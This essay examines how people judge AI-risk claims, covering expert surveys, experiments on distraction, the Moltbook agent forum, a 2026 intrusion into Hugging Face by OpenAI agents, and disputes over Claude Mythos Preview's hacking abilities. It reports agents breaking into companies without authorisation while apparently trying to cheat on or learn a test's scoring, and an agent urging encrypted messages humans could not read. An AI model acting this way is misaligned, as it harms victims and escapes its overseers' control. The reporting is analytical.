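People who can't assess the danger of AI themselves can ask experts, but the experts disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. When asked about the top misconception, one respondent said it was that catastrophe can be ruled out, while another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

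*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each appeared on 21.6 per cent. Experts who left extinction out of their top three may still think it possible, particularly after 2030.

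Some prominent dismissals of AI risk don't depend on how probable a disaster is. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The same reasoning justifies an inexpensive precaution against an unlikely loss. Calling the risk speculative doesn't refute this argument, though the argument doesn't show that an AI disaster is probable enough to matter.

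### Whether warnings of extinction distract from other harms

The Nature editorial assumed that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI catastrophe, five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

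The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases equal about 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effect of presenting a fact as a hazard. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was smaller and not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

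The results for immediate harms were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too. In the second, it lowered their ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. The decline did not recur in the third. The evidence weighs against a large distraction effect but can't exclude a small one. People consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

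*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the result, points out that Hoes publicly called the existential scenario "sci-fi doom". Any bias she had was probably against existential worries, which makes her finding that they don't distract people from other worries about AI somewhat more credible.

Governments may still have limited attention for AI risks even if newspaper readers don't, since a ministry that hires staff to study extinction can't spend the same money on addressing biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open whether institutions neglect those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related claim that talk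 of extinction causes hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, and rapid development then made people more worried about extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, moved people more than warnings about extinction. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they might prefer a result that supports their strategy, but they would also waste their own money on a message that doesn't work.

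Hoes and Gilardi presented every warning as news, so their experiments can't show whether people would respond differently to a warning from a university scientist than to the same warning from a company that sells AI. Elaine Walster's experiment with a convicted criminal suggests they might, since he was most persuasive when he argued against his own interests. Two episodes in 2026 show the same problem outside an experiment.

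### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks, such as posting messages, without a person directing each step. People could read the posts but were not supposed to write any. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). Some posts contained claims of consciousness, declarations founding a religion about crustaceans or announcements of the end of humanity.

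Influential people took the site seriously before anyone had established who wrote the posts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently", according to iAfrica. Elon Musk wrote that it was the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI is supposed to surpass human intelligence. Doubts spread the same weekend. Daily Dot reported evidence that people with the right access key could post as agents, along with a tweet claiming that everything on the site was fake.

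Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* traced one of the more alarming stories to its source. An agent called Eudaemon_0 had urged other agents to use encrypted messages that humans could not read, which looked like preparation for a conspiracy. But the agent's human user had created the messaging app it recommended.

Security researchers then found that outsiders could take over the site. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that the posts about plotting human extinction appeared to be largely fake, and that the researchers were more worried about exposed passwords. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could edit any post. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but its database showed only about 17,000 human owners, and Nagli said he had used his own agent to register a million accounts, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

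People wrote some of the best-known posts. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Stewart's institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he was debunking posts that seemed to support his own side. Particle.news' *Moltbook’s AI-Only Spectacle Unravels* summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which found that a person had written a post Karpathy shared. Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had posed as an agent and posted a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans", according to Euronews (2026). His confession fits the other evidence, but it is also a boast on social media that readers can't easily check.

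Li tried to measure more systematically how many of the agents acted on their own, using 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at a steady rhythm, and that repeated human intervention would disrupt it. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly, 54.8 per cent posted irregularly and the rest fell in between. Li then identified the first account to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness and hostility to humans. None of these accounts posted in a clearly regular pattern.

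The evidence that people produced the posts against humanity is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The first account to publish one was in the middle group, so its timing is weak evidence of who was in control. Li relies more on a 44-hour shutdown of the site that forced operators to reconnect their agents. The share of posts hostile to humans was 0.43 per cent before the shutdown and 0.06 per cent after it. Li infers that people had been producing these posts, but they might have declined just as fast if they were a joke that had lost its novelty.

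Li's main check on the method has a problem too. Irregular posters dominated the first six hours after the restart, which Li attributes to people having to reconnect the regular agents by hand. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by saying that regular posters later increased because those agents needed no manual reconnection. The investigations into particular posts and the site's security are therefore stronger evidence than the timing.

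*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also provides evidence against an organised plot. It reports that agents on Moltbook hardly adapted to one another and that no lasting leaders or shared ideas emerged among them. Agents may still have written some hostile posts without being told to, since a model can imitate fiction about rebellious machines without having any plan. Proving that a machine wrote a hostile post would therefore not make its threat credible.

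### How alarm and dismissal spread

Before the shutdown, only about one Moltbook post in 230 was hostile to humans. But most people saw the site through screenshots, and people rarely share screenshots of agents discussing routine programming problems. Roger Kasperson and colleagues described this kind of process in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials and friends, each of whom selects and interprets what they pass on. The public's response can then have effects far from the original hazard. In Moltbook's case, according to Li, a cryptocurrency rose by 1,800 per cent on the idea that machines had become sentient.

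An amplified danger can still be real. The same process can also make a serious hazard seem smaller, as when people ignore radon, a radioactive gas that collects unseen in houses and causes lung cancer. Judging whether a response is excessive requires examining the hazard itself as well as the publicity.

People also use other people's reactions as evidence, which can lead a large group astray even if everyone reasons sensibly. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of it in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another that year. In a simple version, people judge one after another whether an alarming post is genuine. Each has a private clue that is 60 per cent likely to be right, and can see earlier people's verdicts but not their clues. People who find the evidence evenly balanced follow their own clue.

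If the first two people both say "genuine", the third knows that both had clues pointing that way. Even if her own clue points to a fake, she has two clues against one, so she also says "genuine". The fourth person learns nothing from her verdict, because she would have said the same whatever her clue was. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was, so a thousand people may agree based on only two clues.

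The first two people agree on the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time and on the right one 36 per cent of the time. If they disagree, their clues cancel out and the next two people start again. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer in 16 of every 52 cases, or about 31 per cent. One person with a single clue would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the agreement of a thousand people is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion.

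Unlike the readers in the model, real readers may see other people's evidence as well as their verdicts, and some know far more than others. But the model helps explain why a belief that spread so fast could also collapse within about a week. Such a belief rests on very little evidence, so one solid public finding, such as Wiz's, can reverse it. The model also applies to dismissals, such as the claim that everything on Moltbook was fake. That claim spread before anyone had checked it, and it was exaggerated, because tens of thousands of agents really were posting there.

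### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Outsiders could not check this claim. The company had records of the intrusion, but it also had a possible motive for blaming an AI, since a break-in by a new kind of attacker might be less embarrassing than an ordinary one.

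Hugging Face had not said whose agent it was. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) repeated the company's account on 20 July, and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation after the first reports. At this stage, a reader could reasonably accept that someone had broken in and remain unsure about the rest. A company has little reason to invent a breach that will worry its customers, but it can be wrong about who or what was responsible.

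OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack, and announced this the next day. It had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had its own records of what the models had done and strong reasons not to accuse itself falsely. Even if it admitted responsibility only because Hugging Face would have found out anyway, the admission is no less reliable.

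A third company, Modal Labs, then confirmed that the same models had targeted one of its customers, according to Alo's *AI se otrgao kontroli!*, a Serbian article based on Politico's reporting. Alo also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the breach as the first security incident that had really worried him.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published theirs. METR, which tests what AI models can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators must have relied heavily on OpenAI's records, so they could check its interpretation of those records more easily than they could find anything missing from them. But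 by then the victim, the company responsible and outside investigators all agreed on the central facts.

They agreed less about why the attack had happened. In July, OpenAI said the models had been looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. METR thought the models had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. Neither explanation involves the hostility to people claimed in the Moltbook manifestos. The attack showed that AI agents can do serious unauthorised damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

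The story kept changing after the main facts were clear. In September, Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May. The report came from a small news site, so it deserves less confidence than the August reports.

No survey asked the same people about the attack in July, in August and again afterwards, so it isn't known how quickly the public came to believe it. In the October survey, 73 per cent of Americans, including majorities in every party group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That is more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. A well-documented example may have made hacking more believable, but people probably already found it more plausible than extinction.

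### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, three months before the attack, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organisations so they could improve their defences. Readers of the announcement could not test the model, and Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful AI.

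The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, credited Anthropic with restraint, but in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* he also quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that Anthropic's test had been easier than a real attack, that freely available models could already do much of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further, arguing in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable.

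In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed to a security test on which Mythos scored 83.1 per cent and Anthropic's previous model 66.6 per cent. He thought this looked like solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. The same scores can sound more dramatic when expressed as failures, which fell by nearly half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent of tasks. Either way, the scores don't measure how much more harm the model could do.

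The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

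The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took these results as support for Anthropic's claim and as independent evidence that the model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses. But the results also support part of Marcus's criticism. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The results are harder to reconcile with Schneier's claim, although the institute's published comparison included only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not the small ones he had in mind.

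*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. In February, the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and an OpenAI model substantially exceeded that trend, but it was unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

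### "Misplaced panic"

A second alarm about Mythos began with a graph from METR. In May 2026, METR estimated that Mythos could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, with a success rate of 50%. Frightened posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that success half the time is a low bar, that the tasks involve only software, and that the trend need not continue.

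These are good reasons not to read the graph as a forecast of general intelligence. Marcus acknowledges, however, that METR's stricter graph, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, has the same general shape at a lower level. Reliability also matters less for an attacker than for an employee. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But early failures might alert a real defender to the attack.

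A year earlier, Marcus had written in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's technical paper was mostly careful, but that its blog and tweets dropped the qualifications and other people on Twitter then exaggerated the claims further. The people who amplified the claims were mostly trying to inform others, and unlike on Moltbook, no one invented a false post.

He dismisses the panic but still takes the danger seriously. He wrote in April that Mythos might cause havoc, and he has long called for government oversight and an international treaty. So people who reject a company's warning may still believe that AI is dangerous, and a survey that covers only the danger won't distinguish them from people who trust the company.

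### Advertisement or admission

In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a version of Mythos with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described this as a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release". In 2019, OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, but later released it. Some of the people involved later founded Anthropic.

The later release is weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that really feared misuse might also wait, let others fix their software and then release the model with safeguards. Marcus also noted that the world had not ended, but nobody had predicted that it would within two months, and a quiet period is what one would expect if the restrictions worked. In July, OpenAI's models broke into a real company, which made it harder to dismiss warnings about AI hacking as publicity, but didn't confirm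 what Anthropic had said about Mythos, a different model.

*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel Prize in marketing* quotes Newport's more general argument against developers who warn of disaster. He argues that developers who believe their products could wipe out humanity should stop work at once and lobby others to stop, and that those who don't believe it must be issuing the warnings for some other reason. This leaves out developers who think a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. That belief may be wrong, and it is very convenient for them, but they can hold it sincerely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that the pace needed managing. Such statements would be better evidence of what the companies believe if they then delayed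 products they could have sold.

In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compares the developers to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in a wolf company. He adds that the wolf does eventually come in the fable, whatever the boy's motives.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. *Against credulous AI hype*, which criticises the Mythos coverage, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who pointed out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. With demand rising that fast, Anthropic may have given up a lot of money by keeping a better model off the market. It would have given up less if it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, so its internal sales forecasts and capacity figures would help show the size of the sacrifice. It would also help to know whether the company had planned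 the June release before it issued the warning.

Whether to believe a company's warning also depends on the kind of danger it describes. A company flatters itself when it says its model is too powerful, but not when it admits that its agents attacked another company and that it failed to prevent the attack. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face was mostly an admission of failure, but it also mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". A reader can believe the admission and wait for outside evidence about the capabilities.

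Outside tests can provide that evidence whatever the developer's motives. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that its developer would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. A warning then raises the reader's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If an independent laboratory then gets an alarming result, which it would get for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, the estimate rises to 75 per cent.
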